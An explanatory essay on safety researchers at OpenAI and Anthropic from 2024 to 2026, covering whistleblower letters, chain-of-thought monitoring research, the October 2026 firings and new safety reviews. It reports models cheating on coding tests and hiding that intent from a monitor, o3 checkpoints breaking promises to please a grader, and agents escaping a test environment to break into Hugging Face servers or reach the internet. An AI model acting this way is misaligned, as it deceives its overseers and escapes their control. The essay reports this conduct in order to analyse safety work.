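On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that became known as "Right to Warn". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and four of those still did. All four signed anonymously. The letter asked advanced AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not use agreements or threats to vested equity to stop people from criticising them over risks.
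- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff discuss risks openly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, thought whistleblower protection was sensible but that the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He warned that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, which would make it harder for them to influence the company from inside. The signatories had limited the request to cases where no adequate channel existed or the channel had failed, but that might not reassure a product manager much.

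OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. The hotline met only part of the second request, because a company hotline is not a route to regulators or an independent body. OpenAI had begun to withdraw its nondisparagement terms before the letter came out. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the press coverage deserve most of the credit for the withdrawal, which remains the clearest example of a departure changing the company's behaviour.

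California later enacted some of what the letter had asked for. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within their company, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not give staff a general right to publish confidential information. The former employees were only one of many influences on the law. Kokotajlo and Saunders had backed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, and wrote to its sponsor that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith", but Newsom vetoed the bill.

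It is even harder to find a law that resulted from the Senate testimony. Saunders had called for outside testing and better protection for whistleblowers. Two years later, there was still no comprehensive federal safety law covering OpenAI and its rivals. People in Washington were arguing over competing drafts, including one from Anthropic that Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

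The former employees next acted together in April 2025, when twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Adler, asked to file a brief in OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They opposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. They argued that this control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that managers had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and that its mission would stay the same.

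Less than a month later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board. The former employees got much of what they wanted on this point but probably did not decide the outcome. OpenAI credited its discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to challenge the plan. The brief gave those officials and the public first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had promised its staff.

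### Is moving to a rival any better?

Someone who refuses to work at OpenAI because it is building dangerous technology could object to Anthropic for the same reason. Anthropic also trains frontier models, and according to Hiscott and colleagues, the US government asked it in 2026 to restrict access to two of them because of their hacking abilities. Its safety work is also tied to its product, since the alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, describes both research on risks and work to develop and implement Claude's persona.

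The objection became more pressing in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though not only because of Coxon's resignation. Hiscott and Hendrycks noted in *AISN #81* (2026) that chief executives' calls for a slowdown also contributed.

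Hubinger's reply is bad news about the state of alignment, but it also suggests that senior staff at Anthropic can be candid in public. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), which he adapted from an internal document and published as evhub, he had also said that current models were fairly well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. He thanked Leike among those who had commented on it. Kokotajlo had described a much less open atmosphere at OpenAI. But a company that lets its researchers describe a danger isn't necessarily being cautious, because it can continue to build the models that worry them.

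Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thought the company looked good to people who believe competence and real concern for safety will be enough, and much worse to people who think the technical problems are harder than that.

The reply that companies differ therefore works for some leavers and not for others. Leike had objected to OpenAI's priorities and his team's lack of resources, so his move to a company he expected to do better on both was consistent. A person who thinks nobody should be building these systems yet would need a different reason to join Anthropic. The reply also leaves out that if safety researchers gather at the developer they trust most, they can do less about the models OpenAI trains, except where OpenAI adopts their published methods.

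## What have safety researchers been able to do inside OpenAI since 2024?

OpenAI continued to attract experienced safety researchers after the 2024 departures, but it fired three of them, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. Wang had returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic.

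The experience of safety researchers at OpenAI since 2024 is some of the best evidence on whether a concerned employee can make a company's research or decisions safer. That depends on whether safety staff can do and publish serious research, change decisions, and voice disagreement or work with outsiders without losing their jobs.

### Research on OpenAI's own models

A person or another model can check a model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of planned misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While one model was being trained on coding tasks, a second model read its reasoning and caught it cheating, such as when it made tests pass without solving the problem. When the team penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave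 the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated.

A few months later Korbak, Balesni, Wang and researchers from several rival companies published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with no new experiments. They argued that readable reasoning gives developers a rare chance to catch a model's bad intentions early, but that developers could lose this chance by training models to produce reasoning that looks good or by building models that reason without words. They asked companies to measure how well they can monitor each model and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was a coauthor. But Korbak, Balesni and Wang had started the paper before they joined OpenAI, so it is better evidence of what the company's leaders would endorse than of what a safety researcher could produce there.

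A July 2026 study depended much more on inside access. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the difference by watching the model.

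*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that follows its developers from one that follows the grader. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy would keep the promise more often than the second if the model followed its developers, and less often if it followed the grader.

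The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. In an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

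The result suggests that more reinforcement learning can make models less faithful to their developers. It does not show that the o3 model OpenAI released would behave the same way, because these versions came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The finding is unwelcome for OpenAI, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and outsiders could not have obtained it without the company's help.

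OpenAI therefore lets safety staff do and publish serious work, including work that reflects badly on its methods. How much it holds back is harder to judge. By July 2026 o3 was more than a year old, so the study revealed little about the company's newest models. Brundage complained in 2024 about publishing restrictions, and a list of published papers cannot show what those restrictions kept out. The company has at least kept publishing since the firings, and its *Safety* page lists an October article on how it detects misalignment in its most capable models.

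### Influence on the company's decisions

It is harder to tell whether safety staff have changed what OpenAI does, because the largest changes followed an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

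Later that month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter seeking government support for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety could catch up. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed *Right to Warn* two years earlier. This time 394 did, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after their dismissal. They also credited Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense. Signing was probably much less risky than in 2024, because *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a collective effort and did not accuse the employers of silencing anyone.

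OpenAI soon adopted the word "pacing". On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It gave two main reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It did not mention the employees' letter. "Pacing the frontier" later became one of three policy goals in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the term "anodyne" and pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI took the term from Wang and the other signatories, but there is no public evidence that they caused the August pause.

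OpenAI said that securing its research systems that summer had brought great cost and delays, and that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so safety staff share the power to interrupt other people's work.

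Shlegeris had assumed that managers at a careless company would scrap any safety measure that made other people's work harder. OpenAI's managers accepted several such measures, but only after the accident. Before July, the company did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, also followed an incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model that had used a mistake in the system's settings to get partial internet access. The monitors worked as intended, so the people who built and ran them deserve some credit. OpenAI has not said who argued for the pause or whether anyone opposed it.

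Outside pressure was growing at the same time. Earlier in September, Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked this to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about rogue agents. If that is right, people who had left the industry's leading companies helped create pressure that staff inside could use.

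Safety cases are the change most clearly traceable to safety staff. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme to develop them and lost her job within days of the company publishing *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The paper said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to do rigorously for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

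In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a related requirement. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before release. According to EconoTimes, the company said it had held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presented the new safeguards as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The most likely explanation is that staff had already been working on similar ideas and the incident made managers willing to fund them. However, an outside body cannot easily check how strict the reviews are, and OpenAI still decides what evidence is enough.

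The three researchers were particularly concerned with being able to monitor models' reasoning, and this was becoming harder. Korbak had helped investigate why the written reasoning of Astra-class models was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. He and his colleagues wrote that frontier models in general were becoming harder to monitor, a year after they had asked companies to prevent this.

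### The merger of safety and research

OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the Preparedness team's work on severe risks, moved to another role in 2025 and later became head of recruiting. In February 2026 the company closed the Mission Alignment team, which Achiam had set up in 2024, and made Achiam chief futurist. Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems, left in July 2026, and OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research.

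Critics can see a merger like this as diluting safety work. Safety researchers may report to managers whose main task is to produce better models, and there may be no senior executive responsible only for safety. In a dispute about compute or a launch date, the researchers' case might never reach the chief executive. The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute after Sutskever stopped coming to work shows how much a team can depend on a powerful advocate.

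The merger could also bring safety staff closer to important decisions. Someone who works alongside the people training a model can notice a bad incentive in the training and help fix it, while a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. Ball had made a similar argument for spreading responsibility for alignment across every team. In August OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, which closer integration should make easier. But the announcement came within weeks of both the merger and the Hugging Face incident, so the merger may have had little to do with the change. The organisation chart is weak evidence either way, and it matters more who can stop a training run and whether they can do so against a research manager's wishes.

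### The firings of October 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine some of its internal records, a kind of cooperation that safety researchers had wanted for years. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access.

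On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A week later the three published their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and each described the dismissal on X.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher was given, by their own account | The researcher's answer |
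|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Mikita Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of his work with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
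| Jasmine Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each of the three researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled.

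Several points remain disputed:

- **Whether the rules were clear.** OpenAI says they were. The researchers say that the investigation had no precedent, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that they acted within the norms of the time.
- **Whether contact with METR was a reason.** Korbak says it was the only one he heard. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which seems to imply that this work was part of it. But it did not connect the firings to METR in its reply to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
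- **Whether the three leaked to the press.** On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about the technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. The researchers deny being the source and say the article damaged their own efforts to agree limits with other companies.
- **Why OpenAI acted.** Balesni believes it fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

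Employers often avoid giving details about dismissals for legal reasons, so OpenAI's vagueness does not show that it lacks evidence. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct. Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken written rules that managers had previously chosen not to enforce, and it would then matter a great deal why the managers began enforcing them. OpenAI had also cited alleged leaks when it fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024, and outsiders could not settle that dispute either.

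The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. Employees who cannot see the evidence know only that two people who worked closely with outside safety organisations lost their jobs, as did a leader of the safety-case programme, so the cautious response is to say less to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to prevent this by setting out how employees may work with such organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models.

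OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. In November it said employees could flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure and that its Safety Advisory Group would handle disagreements. It also said outside parties test its most capable models. This kind of testing is narrower than the continuing, employee-like access Altman had promised, according to the researchers' letter.

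### Robinson's resignation and the people who stayed

David Robinson resigned in the same week. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a 3 October essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company's culture was broken. Press reports did not connect his resignation to the firings.

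Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought the rush from one launch to the next left them too little time to be careful.

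*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures only partly answer a complaint about culture, because people in a hurry can follow a new procedure badly. OpenAI had stronger evidence against this complaint that week, when it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. One shelved launch does not refute someone who worked on twelve launches, but it shows that a bad test result could stop a release.

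Safety staff who remain at OpenAI have said much less in public than those who left. They have a financial stake in the company and, since October, a new reason to be careful, so their silence is hard to interpret. The three people OpenAI fired have given the fullest recent account of why a safety researcher would want to work there. They wrote that until their last week they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on outside experts. They counted the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. Like Leike in 2024, they asked their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission and did not tell them to leave.
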